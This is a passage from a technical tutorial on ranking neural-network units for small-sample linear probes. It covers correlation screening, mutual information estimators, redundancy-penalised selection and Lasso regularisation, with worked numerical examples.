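None of these corrections is enough if the vector is an average over tokens. A value of 2,500 on the first token adds 50 to the average over a 50-token text but only 25 over a 100-token text, so the unit effectively measures the length of the text. The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token, but it doesn't work for every model. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along the first principal component. Excluding the first position reduced it from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7 per cent. (A researcher who applies PCA to such a layer should therefore expect the first component to be useless.)

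### What correlation screening guarantees

Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, gave this kind of ranking a theoretical basis. They assume that the response is a weighted sum of a few relevant variables plus noise. Their method, sure independence screening, keeps the k variables with the largest absolute correlations, where k is less than the number of labelled samples, n. They suggest, for example, setting k to n/log n, which is about 66 for 400 labels. They proved that, under certain conditions, the probability of keeping every relevant variable approaches 1 as n grows, even if the total number of variables grows exponentially with a power of n.

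The theorem has four main conditions:

- The variables follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a joint normal distribution, and the noise is normal.
- No relevant weight is too small. Weights may shrink as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n.
- The variables are not too strongly correlated with one another.
- Every relevant variable correlates with the response on its own, without help from the others.

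The list of variables to keep must be longer when the signals are weaker or the variables are more strongly correlated with each other. In one simulation with 200 examples and 1,000 independent variables, keeping the top 50 was enough to include all eight relevant ones with high probability. But the signals were strong, with each relevant weight at least as large as the standard deviation of the noise.

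The theorem guarantees that screening keeps the relevant units, but most of the 66 units it keeps could still be useless. Fan and Lv therefore follow screening with a method such as Lasso that prunes the list. Like Ng's bound, the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so we can't use it to tell whether 400 labels are enough. The original version was for continuous responses, but *Sure independence screening in generalized linear models with NP-dimensionality* (2009) extends the approach to models such as logistic regression, scoring each variable by how well it by itself predicts the label.

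### Relevant units with no correlation of their own

The fourth condition is the most likely to fail in a neural network. Suppose unit A is the sum of an error signal (+1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones) and a topic effect with a standard deviation of 2. Unit B contains only the topic effect. Unit A's correlation with the label is 0.45, and alone it classifies 69 per cent of answers correctly. Unit B's correlation is zero, so screening discards it. But A minus B is the error signal, so a linear probe with both units would make no mistakes. The topic effect won't cancel so neatly in real units, but topic probably does affect many units at once.

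Fan and Lv simulated a similar case, with four relevant variables, one of which had no correlation with the response. With 1,000 variables and up to 70 examples, screening never found all four in 200 attempts, and neither did Lasso. They proposed screening in rounds. The first round selects a few variables and fits a model to them, and the next screens the remaining variables against the residuals, the part of the response that the model did not predict. In the example above, unit B does correlate with the residuals from unit A. Screening in rounds found all four variables every time, but Fan and Lv did not prove how far it relaxes their conditions.

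### Lists filled with near-copies

When near-copies take the places of other units in a ranking, the loss depends on how similar the copies are. Suppose fifty units each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label and 0.95 with each other, and another unit, uncorrelated with them, has a correlation of 0.3 with the label. The top fifty are then all near-copies. Their average has a correlation of 0.51 with the label, barely better than one copy alone, while the best combination of one copy and the weaker unit reaches 0.58.

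Overlapping units can still be useful. If the fifty units correlated with each other at only 0.5, their average would correlate with the label at 0.70, because averaging cancels much of their separate noise. A researcher removing duplicates should therefore skip a unit only if its correlation with one already chosen is high, for example above 0.9. Fan and Lv suggest grouping highly correlated variables and combining each group into one new variable, which keeps the benefit of averaging.

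Correlation between variables also makes the relevant ones harder to find, because irrelevant variables then correlate with the response through the relevant ones. In another of Fan and Lv's simulations, with 1,000 variables and only 20 examples, screening found all three relevant variables in 20.5 per cent of attempts when the variables were independent and 8.5 per cent when every pair had a correlation of 0.9. With 70 examples, it found all three in at least 97 per cent of attempts in both cases.

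### Responses that go up and down

A unit might be near zero for right answers and either strongly positive or strongly negative for wrong ones. If the positive and negative values balance, the class means are equal and the unit's correlation with the label is zero. Rank correlation doesn't help, because it also measures only a consistent rise or fall. Mutual information can detect such a unit. But a linear probe could make little use of it, so missing it matters mainly when the final classifier is nonlinear, such as a random forest.

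### Confounders such as answer length

A unit can also rank highly because it tracks something else that correlates with the label, such as answer length. Suppose half of 400 answers are long, and 70 per cent of the long answers are wrong but only 30 per cent of the short ones. A unit that is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones has a correlation of 0.4 with the label, though it only encodes length. It would outrank a unit that responds to errors themselves with a correlation of 0.3. But it would not help predict errors on new questions where long and short answers are wrong equally often.

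If the researcher has measured the confounder z, she can rank by partial correlation instead, which removes the part of the relationship that z accounts for linearly:

r(x,y | z) = (r(x,y) − r(x,z) r(y,z)) / √( (1 − r(x,z)²)(1 − r(y,z)²) ).

Suppose a unit correlates with length at 0.9 and with the label at 0.36, and length and the label correlate at 0.4. The numerator of the unit's partial correlation with the label, controlling for length, is 0.36 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0, so the unit drops to the bottom of the ranking. The researcher can instead choose right and wrong answers of similar length, which works even if the effect of length is not linear but leaves fewer labelled examples.

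Many confounders are harder to anticipate than length. When Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons by correlation with a model's loss on arithmetic questions, the top neuron distinguished multiplication questions that could be answered from the last digit alone. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same difficulty in choosing negative examples. If a dataset for finding a "politician" neuron contrasts politicians' names with random words, a neuron for people in general will score well, but if it contrasts them only with other people's names, a neuron that responds to anything political will score well.

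## Ranking units by mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It responds to any difference in the activation's distribution between the classes, including one in spread or shape, whereas correlation with the label measures only a shift in the average. Gurnee and colleagues list mutual information among the natural scoring rules for neurons.

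Uncertainty here means entropy. If a share q of the answers is wrong, the label's entropy in bits is

H(Y) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q).

This is 1 bit when half the answers are wrong and 0 when all or none are. If H(Y|X) is the average entropy that remains after learning the unit's activation, then the mutual information is

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

The mutual information between a continuous unit's activation and the class label is Σ p(y) ∫ p(x|y) log₂( p(x|y) / p(x) ) dx, where the sum runs over the two classes, p(x|y) is the density of activations within class y, and p(x) is the density over all examples. It is zero only if the unit's activations have the same distribution in both classes.

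The remaining entropy can't be negative, so no unit can have more mutual information with the label than H(Y), which is at most 1 bit. When 10 of 1,760 examples are positive, the limit is 0.05 bits. A score of 0.04 bits would therefore be excellent on that dataset and poor on a balanced one. (Software often uses natural logarithms and reports nats. One nat is 1.44 bits.)

If two variables are jointly normal with correlation r, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1−r²). Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger use this formula to test their estimators in *Estimating Mutual Information*. A 0/1 label isn't normal, and at r = 0.9 the formula gives 1.2 bits, which is above the 1-bit maximum for such a label. The formula is accurate for units that correlate more weakly with the label. If the activations are normal in both classes, with means one standard deviation apart, r is 0.45 and both the formula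 and the exact calculation give 0.16 bits. When every unit's activations are normal with equal spread in the two classes, mutual information rises with |r|, so ranking units by either measure gives the same order.

### A unit with information but no correlation

The rankings differ for a unit whose activation is either high or low for wrong answers and in between for right ones. The following example uses a made-up unit and 400 answers.

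| | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Right answers | 20 | 160 | 20 |

If the three levels are −1, 0 and 1, both classes average 0, so the correlation is zero. But 80 per cent of the answers at either extreme are wrong, compared with 20 per cent of those in the middle. The remaining entropy at every level is that of an 80/20 split, 0.72 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. A unit would need a correlation of about 0.57 to have the same mutual information under the Gaussian formula.

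A decision tree could classify 80 per cent of these answers correctly with two thresholds on this unit's activation. A linear probe on this unit alone has only one threshold, so it could classify at most 65 per cent correctly.

### Estimating it with bins

The table gives the mutual information directly because the unit takes only three values. Real activations are continuous, so a researcher must estimate the mutual information from a few hundred points drawn from two unknown densities. The simplest approach is to sort the answers by activation, cut the list into bins with equal numbers of answers, and treat each bin as one value in a table. Bins of equal width work badly for a unit with massive activations, because one value of 2,000 can leave all the ordinary values in a single bin. *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* (2025) bins activations to measure the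 information that groups of neurons share.

Binning overestimates the information in a useless unit. If half of all answers are wrong, a bin of 40 answers will rarely contain exactly 20 wrong ones, and any imbalance lowers the remaining entropy, which raises the estimate. With b bins and n answers, the average overestimate is about (b−1)/(2n) nats. For ten bins, this is about 0.02 bits with 400 answers and 0.2 bits with 40.

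Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, shows how the estimate depends on bin size. It equals the label's entropy for every unit when each bin holds one sample, and falls to zero when a single bin holds them all. A bin size somewhere in between gives the right estimate, but the best size depends on the unknown shape of the distributions. For 10,000 samples and a three-valued label, Ross found that the best size was about 100 samples per bin when the distributions were square waves and about 600 when they were normal.

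### Ross's nearest-neighbour estimator

Ross's own method avoids bins. It adapts one that Kraskov and colleagues had developed for two continuous variables, and works as follows (k here counts neighbours, not selected units):

1. For each answer, find the k-th nearest answer of the same class, measured by the unit's activation, and note the distance.
2. Count all the answers of either class within that distance, including that neighbour but not the answer itself. Call this count m.
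3. Combine the counts: I = ψ(n) + ψ(k) − average of ψ(n_y) − average of ψ(m), where n_y is the number of answers in each answer's own class.

The digamma function ψ behaves much like a logarithm, with ψ(1) ≈ −0.577 and ψ(m+1) = ψ(m) + 1/m. If the classes are far apart on this unit, the nearest answers all belong to the same class and m stays close to k. If the classes are mixed, answers of the other class lie among the nearest answers, so m is larger and the estimate is lower.

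Here is the calculation for eight made-up answers with k = 1.

| Activation | 10 | 14 | 28 | 33 | 39 | 60 | 65 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Distance to nearest of same class | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The right answer with activation 60 is 21 away from the nearest other right answer, at 39. The wrong answers at 65 and 71 also lie within that distance, so m is 3. Six of the eight answers have an m of 1, so ψ(m) exceeds ψ(k) only for the other two, by 1 and 1.5, which averages 0.313 over all eight. Each class has four answers, so the class sizes contribute ψ(8) − ψ(4) = 0.760. The estimate is 0.760 − 0.313 = 0.447 nats, or 0.64 bits. The correlation is exactly zero because both classes have an average activation of 40.

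With k = 2 the same data give only 0.02 bits, and with k = 3 they give 0.09. The wrong answers come in two pairs, so the second-nearest wrong answer is always in the other pair, with most of the right answers in between. An estimator can't detect a cluster with fewer than k+1 members. The estimate can also be too high. If the two classes had been perfectly separated, k = 1 would have given 0.760 nats (1.1 bits), which is more than the label's entropy.

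On simulated datasets of 400 and 10,000 points, Ross found the nearest-neighbour method far more accurate than binning, unless the bin size happened to be right. Setting k = 3 worked well. Ross judged accuracy by comparing the estimates with the true values, but a ranking needs only the right order, which would not change if the estimate for every unit were 0.02 bits too high.

### What few labels do to the ranking

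Ross's estimator has no upward bias for units whose activations are unrelated to the label. For such a unit, samples of the two classes appear in random order around any given sample, so the digamma terms cancel exactly on average. Kraskov and colleagues found the same lack of bias in simulations of their own estimators, but had no proof.

Because the estimates for useless units average zero, many of them are negative. True mutual information is never negative, so the usual Python implementation, scikit-learn's *_mutual_info.py*, replaces negative estimates with zero. The documentation for scikit-learn's *mutual_info_classif*, which scores features against a class label, includes an example in which six of ten features get exactly zero. With 4,096 units, thousands may tie at zero, including some that are weakly informative. This hardly matters to someone who keeps the top 100 units, but someone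 who keeps half would be choosing some of them arbitrarily.

The larger problem is variance. Increasing k reduces it but also smooths out fine detail. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k of 2 to 4 for measuring information, but a very large k, up to half the number of samples, for testing whether two variables are independent. Screening thousands of mostly useless units is closer to testing independence, so with a few hundred labels, a k of 10 or 20 is probably better than scikit-learn's default of 3.

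Rare positives cause another problem. When a class has k or fewer members, scikit-learn lowers k for that class, and it ignores the example if there is only one. A developer with a single confirmed case of deception would therefore get a score of zero for every unit. Correlation and mean difference would still rank the units, though poorly.

Repeated values also cause problems, because they make the distance to a neighbour zero. Latents of a sparse autoencoder are exactly zero on most examples, and activations stored at low precision may also repeat. Kraskov and colleagues recommend adding a tiny amount of random noise to separate repeated values, and scikit-learn does this automatically for units it treats as continuous. But if the data is in sparse-matrix format, which is a natural way to store latents, scikit-learn by default treats every distinct value as a separate category, so each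 answer with a unique value gets its own bin. A useless latent that is active on half of 400 balanced answers, with a different value each time, would then score about 0.5 bits.

### When the flexibility costs too much

Correlation reflects only a difference in mean activation between the two classes, while mutual information reflects any difference in the distribution of activations, so more kinds of chance variation can raise a useless unit's score. With 400 answers split evenly between the classes and 4,096 independent useless units, the largest correlation among the useless units is typically about 0.19, and the largest mutual information with ten bins is about 0.06 bits, by standard approximations. An informative unit with normally distributed activations and a true correlation of 0.2 would rank above all the useless units about 60 per cent of the time by correlation, but only about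 20 per cent of the time by ten-bin mutual information. With three bins, the latter figure rises to about a third.

A nearest-neighbour estimate with k = 3 probably ranks units less accurately than an estimate with ten bins. For a unit unrelated to the class, the third neighbour of the same class is typically about the sixth neighbour overall, so each count depends on about six answers, whereas each bin holds 40.

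The high-or-low unit in the earlier table has 0.28 bits of mutual information, so it would easily stand out from the useless units, but correlation would miss it. Mutual information is therefore worth using, despite its extra noise, if some units respond strongly in this way and the final classifier is nonlinear. For a linear probe trained on a few hundred labels, correlation is usually the better ranking.

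Whatever the shape of the response, mutual information has the advantage of staying the same under any continuous one-to-one transformation of a unit, such as rescaling it or taking the logarithm of positive values. A single extreme activation also has little effect on the estimate when there are hundreds of answers, because it alters only a few counts.

### Units that are informative only together

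Scoring units one at a time can fail completely, even with unlimited labels. Suppose an answer is wrong exactly when one of two units is high and the other is low, a pattern called XOR ("exclusive or"), and all four combinations are equally common. Half the answers are wrong whether unit A is high or low, so unit A has zero mutual information with the label, and the same is true of unit B. Together the two units determine the label, so their joint mutual information with it is 1 bit.

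A linear probe couldn't use the pair even if screening had kept it. The four combinations are the corners of a square, and each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners, so no straight line can separate the classes. A decision tree with both units would make no mistakes.

Mutual information also misses the topic unit from the discussion of correlation, because that unit is independent of the label.

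Scoring pairs instead of single units would find a strong XOR. The 8.4 million pairs of 4,096 units are few enough to score, but the best score expected by chance rises with the number of candidates. If each pair's score is the correlation between the label and whether the two units are on opposite sides of their medians, the best of 8.4 million useless pairs would typically reach about 0.26 with 400 labels.

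### Penalising redundancy

Ranking by mutual information alone has the same trouble with near-copies as ranking by correlation. A common remedy is minimum redundancy maximum relevance, or mRMR, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2005. It picks units one at a time. The first is the unit with the most information about the label, and each later one maximises

I(Xⱼ;Y) − average of I(Xⱼ;Xₛ) over the units s already selected.

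The search is greedy, like forward selection. *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (2012) notes that this search tends to find a set that is only locally optimal.

The penalty term in mRMR does not involve the label, so a researcher can estimate it from thousands of unlabelled prompts, which is useful when labels are scarce. But the penalty can be much too large, because a unit can carry at most 1 bit of information about a binary label, while the information two continuous units share has no upper limit.

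Conditional mutual information, I(Xⱼ;Y|Xₛ), measures more directly what a candidate would add. It is the information that unit j provides about the label when unit s is already known. The table below uses the Gaussian formula to compare the two scores, in bits, when the one unit already selected has a correlation of 0.5 with the label.

| Candidate | Correlation with label | Correlation with selected unit | Information alone | mRMR score | Conditional information |
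|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.21 | −1.47 | 0.01 |
| Partly overlapping | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Weak but independent | 0.3 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both scores reject the near-copy and favour the weak but independent unit. But mRMR gives the partly overlapping unit the same score as a useless one, even though the overlapping unit would add almost as much as the weak one. With thousands of useless units, noise in the estimates would rank many of them above it.

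Conditional information can also identify the second unit of an XOR pair. Once unit A is in the set, unit B has 1 bit of conditional information about the label. But unit A has no information about the label by itself, so a greedy search would select it only by luck.

Ideally, the researcher would condition on all the selected units at once, but this soon becomes impossible with few labels. Splitting each of ten units into high and low, for example, creates 1,024 combinations for 400 answers. Nearest-neighbour methods also have this problem. *MIST* (2025), which trains a neural network to estimate mutual information, reports that the nearest-neighbour estimator of Kraskov and colleagues gave values that were too low for all the medium- and high-dimensional data in its tests.

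Practical methods therefore look at pairs. Joint mutual information (JMI) scores each candidate unit j by summing I(Xⱼ,Xₛ;Y) over the units s already selected. Each term equals I(Xₛ;Y) + I(Xⱼ;Y|Xₛ), and I(Xₛ;Y) is the same for every candidate, so JMI ranks candidates by their average conditional information, I(Xⱼ;Y|Xₛ). Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012) showed in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation* that mRMR, JMI and many similar criteria approximate the same objective, which is to maximise the probability of the true labels given the selected features. They concluded from a large set of experiments that JMI offers the best trade-off between accuracy, stability and flexibility with small samples.

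An average can still let duplicates through. If ten units are already selected, a near-copy of one adds almost no information to that unit but may add a lot to each of the other nine. Conditional mutual information maximisation would exclude the near-copy because it uses the lowest pairwise value instead of the average. All these conditional terms require labels, unlike the mRMR penalty.

### Choosing which examples to label

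*Active Feature Selection for the Mutual Information Criterion* (Schnapp and Sabato, 2020) covers the case where a researcher has many unlabelled examples and can choose which ones to label, instead of starting with a fixed labelled set. The aim is to find the features that would have the highest mutual information with the label if every example were labelled.

Their method assumes that each feature takes a few discrete values, so activations would need binning first. The label's entropy is the same for all features, which means that ranking by mutual information is equivalent to ranking by the lowest remaining entropy,

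H(Y|X) = Σ p(v) H(q(v)),

where p(v) is the share of examples with value v and q(v) is the share of those that are positive. The unlabelled data already supply p(v), so labels are needed only to estimate q(v).

The method directs labels to values that are common and for which an error in q(v) matters most. A small error hardly changes the entropy when q(v) is near one half, because entropy is almost flat there. After accounting for the likely size of the sampling error, errors matter most when q(v) is about 8 or 92 per cent. The method also uses confidence limits so that an unlucky early estimate doesn't stop it from sampling a value again.

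The method also concentrates on features that may or may not belong in the selection. At each step it lists the features with the best current estimates, then makes a second list using pessimistic estimates for the features on the first list and optimistic ones for the rest. Features that appear on only one list are uncertain, and the method next labels the example that should reduce this uncertainty most. A correction favours combinations of values that are underrepresented among the labelled examples. If the estimates for the leading features stop changing, the method picks the remaining examples to label at random, in case the earlier choices made the estimates misleading.

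Schnapp and Sabato tested this on seven datasets with between 167 and 4,862 features, including handwritten digits, and selected up to 20 features. In every experiment, the selected features had at least about as much mutual information with the label as those from the best of three alternatives, one of which was labelling randomly chosen examples. The advantage grew with the number of features selected. None of the datasets consisted of neural network activations, and the experiments did not measure the accuracy of a classifier trained on the selected features.

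This way of labelling also makes the labelled examples a non-random sample, so a probe's AUROC on them may differ from its AUROC on ordinary data. The researcher would need to label a separate random test set, which uses up some of the labels the method saves.

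## Ranking units by Lasso coefficients

The Lasso fits all the units in one linear model, whereas correlation and mutual information score units one at a time. Its L1 penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero, and the researcher then ranks the units by the absolute value of their weights.

With squared loss, the Lasso looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

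The first term measures the error on the n labelled examples, and λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. Squared loss treats the labels 0 and 1 as ordinary numbers, which is crude but usually good enough for ranking. The logistic version keeps the loss of an ordinary probe and changes only the penalty:

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

### Soft thresholding

Suppose every unit has mean 0 and variance 1, and let cⱼ be the average of xᵢⱼ(yᵢ − ȳ) over the examples. This is the unit's correlation with the label times the label's standard deviation, so ranking by |cⱼ| is the same as ranking by |rⱼ|. If the units are also uncorrelated with one another in the sample, the squared-loss objective simplifies to a constant plus

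Σⱼ [ ½(wⱼ − cⱼ)² + λ|wⱼ| ].

Each weight now has its own term, so the researcher can minimise them separately. For a positive weight, the slope of the term is wⱼ − cⱼ + λ, which is zero at wⱼ = cⱼ − λ. That solution is positive only if cⱼ is larger than λ. Negative weights work the same way, and if |cⱼ| is at most λ the minimum is at zero. Hence

wⱼ = sign(cⱼ) × max(|cⱼ| − λ, 0).

This operation, called soft thresholding, moves every value towards zero by λ and sets any value that would cross zero to zero. An L2 penalty would only divide each cⱼ by a constant, so no weight would become exactly zero.

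With squared loss and uncorrelated units, the Lasso ranks units in the same order as correlation and cuts the list off at λ, so any difference between the two rankings comes from correlation among the units. With logistic loss, the first unit to get a nonzero weight as λ falls is still the one with the highest correlation, but later weights need not follow the formula. At most n − 1 standardised columns can be mutually uncorrelated in a sample of size n, so with 400 labels, some of 4,096 units must be correlated in the data even if they are all independent in the model.

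### Coordinate descent and the path of solutions

There is no such formula for correlated units, but soft thresholding still does most of the work. Friedman, Hastie and colleagues (2007), in *Pathwise coordinate optimization*, describe a simple algorithm called coordinate descent. It updates one weight at a time while holding the others fixed:

wⱼ ← soft threshold of ( wⱼ + average of xᵢⱼeᵢ ), where eᵢ is the current prediction error on example i.

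The quantity in brackets measures how strongly unit j is related to what the other units do not predict. The algorithm cycles through the units until the weights stop changing.

Consider an example with four made-up units and a label scaled to variance 1, so that cⱼ is the correlation between unit j and the label. Units 1 to 4 have correlations of 0.50, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 with the label. Unit 2 is a noisy copy of unit 1, has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and is related to the label only through it. Unit 3 has a correlation of 0.5 with unit 1 and 0.45 with unit 2. Unit 4 is uncorrelated with the other three units.

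With λ = 0.1 and all weights starting at zero, the first pass sets unit 1's weight to 0.50 − 0.1 = 0.40. For unit 2, the remainder is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.09, which is below λ, so its weight stays at zero. For unit 3, the remainder is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, and subtracting λ gives a weight of 0.10. Unit 4's weight becomes 0.25. On the second pass, unit 1's weight falls to 0.35 because unit 3 now predicts some of the same variation, and unit 3's weight rises to 0.125. After a few more passes, the weights settle at the values in the second-to-last row below.

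| λ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

Unit 2 has the second-highest correlation with the label, but the Lasso never gives it a nonzero weight. Correlation screening for two units would pick units 1 and 2, which together explain 25 per cent of the label's variance, no more than unit 1 does alone. The Lasso picks units 1 and 4, which together explain 37 per cent.

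The table also shows how the solution changes with λ. Software usually starts at the smallest λ for which every weight is zero and lowers it in steps, using each solution as the starting point for the next, which is fast. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, computed solutions for 100 values of λ, with 1,000 variables and 100 examples, in about 0.02 seconds. With squared loss, each weight changes linearly with λ between the values at which a unit enters or leaves. A unit's weight can shrink back to zero as other units enter, so the units selected at one λ may not include all those selected at a larger one. A Lasso ranking therefore depends on λ, and anyone reporting one should state the value.

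The Lasso can also find some units that screening misses. In the earlier example of an error signal mixed with a topic effect, the pure topic unit has no correlation with the label. But once the Lasso gives the mixed unit a weight, the prediction errors include some of the topic effect, and the topic unit enters with a negative weight at about λ = 0.21. With 400 labels and thousands of useless units, the largest chance correlation is about 0.19, so the topic unit enters only slightly before the first useless one. With fewer labels it would probably enter after many of them, which may be why the Lasso also failed in Fan and Lv's simulation of a similar case.

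*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares the two kinds of ranking for detecting machine-written text from BERT's activations. It selected one list of neurons with an L1 penalty and another by scoring each neuron's AUROC separately. It then tested each list on a dense probe by replacing the activation of every neuron outside the list with that neuron's average. For text from four generators, the probe's performance fell by at most 0.11 percentage points when it kept the 58 to 74 neurons on the L1 list, and by 0.52 to 6.90 points when it kept the 238 to 784 on the AUROC list. This is consistent with the idea that separate scoring selects overlapping neurons. However, the test reused the dense probe's weights, which may favour a list from another jointly fitted linear model. Performance might have fallen less with a probe retrained on the AUROC list.

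### Standardising, choosing the penalty and refitting

Like the L2 penalty, the L1 penalty puts units with small activations at a disadvantage. In LLaMA2-7B, a typical unit would need a weight about 470 times that of the unit with the largest activations to change the score by the same amount, so its penalty would also be about 470 times as large. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) recommends scaling all variables to the same variance, because the solution would otherwise depend on the units of measurement.

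The usual way to choose λ is to compare the cross-validated error at each point on the path. One common choice is the λ with the lowest average error. Another is the largest λ whose error is within one standard error of that minimum, which gives a shorter list of units. With few labels the standard error is large, so the second choice may remove every unit. *Subgrouping by gene expression profiles to improve relapse risk prediction*, a study of childhood leukaemia, allows for this possibility.

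Some researchers fix the penalty instead. Scikit-learn's logistic regression sets it through C and sums the loss over the n examples instead of averaging it, so the λ used here equals 1/(nC). Cavus and colleagues left C at 1.0, which makes the penalty weaker relative to the average loss as the number of labels grows.

After selection, the weights are still too small, because soft thresholding shrinks the useful ones as well. In the table, units 1 and 4 have weights of 0.20 and 0.05 at λ = 0.3. Refitting the model on those two units without a penalty gives 0.50 and 0.35. Gurnee and colleagues always retrained a logistic regression on the chosen neurons, whichever method had ranked them. Hastie and colleagues studied a compromise called the relaxed Lasso, which mixes the two sets of weights:

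γ × (Lasso weights) + (1 − γ) × (refitted weights),

with γ between 0 and 1 chosen on validation data. In their simulations it predicted about as well as or better than every other method in nearly all settings. It keeps the shrinkage when the data are noisy and removes it when they are not. For a logistic probe, refitting with no penalty at all is risky when labels are scarce. If the selected units separate the training classes perfectly, the weights grow without limit, so it is safer to keep a mild L2 penalty.

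### Why cross-validation keeps too many units

The penalty must be strong enough to exclude useless units, but increasing it also shrinks the weights of useful units further.

Suppose a researcher has 400 labels and 300 mutually uncorrelated units. Ten units each have a true correlation of 0.2 with the label, and the other 290 are useless. By the soft-thresholding formula, the prediction error due to wrong weights is lowest at a λ of about 0.06, which keeps about 35 useless units along with the ten informative ones. Raising λ to 0.11 would leave only about one useless unit, but it would also shrink the informative weights from 0.2 to about 0.09 and roughly double the error. Cross-validation measures only prediction, so it tends to choose the smaller penalty and the longer list. Refitting only the units that survive the larger penalty would reduce the error to about half the Lasso's minimum.

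The penalty that predicts best can select the wrong variables even when there is plenty of data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, with one relevant variable and a growing number of unrelated ones, the probability of this penalty selecting the wrong set approaches 1 as the number of examples grows. A larger penalty can recover the right set. In *Inconsistency of cross-validation for structure learning in Gaussian graphical models*, Lyu, Tai and colleagues (2023) extended the result to more general patterns of correlation and proved that cross-validation approaches the best-predicting penalty. They suggest choosing the Lasso penalty λ by the extended Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each variable kept and a larger one when there are more candidates. This criterion did well in their simulations, especially with many variables.

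Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, give an example with dimensions close to a probe's. For each of 115 samples of a bacterium, they had the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of vitamin B2 production. They kept six genes that correlated well with production and shuffled the rest across samples, which destroyed any real connection. The Lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes.

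A Lasso probe with 14 useless units may still predict well, because their weights are small. A different classifier trained on the same units, such as the random forest that Liu and colleagues used, doesn't use those weights, so they no longer limit the effect of the useless units.

### What goes wrong with few labels

When there are more units than examples, a Lasso solution generally has no more nonzero weights than there are examples. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) proves this for squared and logistic loss, provided the activations come from a continuous distribution. A researcher who asks for the top 100 units from 60 examples therefore gets at least 40 units with a weight of zero. All zero-weight units are tied, so the sorting routine chooses among them arbitrarily, perhaps by position in the vector. In practice, the number of nonzero weights is often much smaller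 than the number of examples, because a penalty strong enough to exclude most useless units leaves only a handful.

Correlated units cause a different problem. If two identical units have a total weight of 0.4, splitting it as 0.4 and 0, 0.2 and 0.2, or 0 and 0.4 gives the same predictions and penalty. Tibshirani shows that whenever a Lasso problem has several solutions, they share the same fitted values and total absolute weight. Coordinate descent would give the whole 0.4 to whichever unit it updated first.

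Exact duplicates are rare among continuous activations, but near-copies cause almost the same problem. Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.95 with each other and the same true correlation of 0.5 with the label, but in one sample their correlations with the label are 0.51 and 0.49. The Lasso then leaves out the second unit until λ falls to 0.11. With 100 labels, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 0.03 between the two label correlations, so another sample could easily swap which unit is left out while hardly changing the probe's accuracy.

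Even with unlimited labels, the Lasso may not select the right units. To recover the true set, it needs the relevant units not to predict any irrelevant unit too well, a requirement called the irrepresentable condition. To check it, one predicts each irrelevant unit from the relevant units by least squares, reverses the sign of any coefficient whose relevant unit has a negative weight in the true model, and adds up the coefficients. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant unit.

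For example, suppose two uncorrelated units each have a true weight of 0.3, and an irrelevant unit has a correlation of 0.6 with both. These correlations add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. The irrelevant unit's correlation with the label is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is higher than that of either relevant unit. It therefore enters the model first and stays in at every smaller penalty above zero. If its correlations with the two units were each 0.4, they would add up to 0.8 and the Lasso could exclude it.

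Checking the condition on real activations requires already knowing which units are relevant. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that strong correlations in language model activations violate it. That finding applies to the directions a sparse autoencoder learns, not to units in a probe. With thousands of correlated units, the condition is unlikely to hold for all of them.

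### Elastic net and adaptive thresholding

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, adds an L2 penalty to the Lasso:

squared loss + λ₁ Σ |wⱼ| + (λ₂/2) Σ wⱼ².

The elastic net's squared penalty favours splitting weight evenly between identical units. Splitting a weight of 0.4 evenly between two of them gives a sum of squares of 0.08, compared with 0.16 for giving it all to one. The penalty makes the solution unique, and strongly correlated units tend to enter or leave the model together. Zou noted in a talk on the method that it also removes the Lasso's limit of n selected units. In coordinate descent, the only change is to divide each soft-thresholded value by 1 + λ₂.

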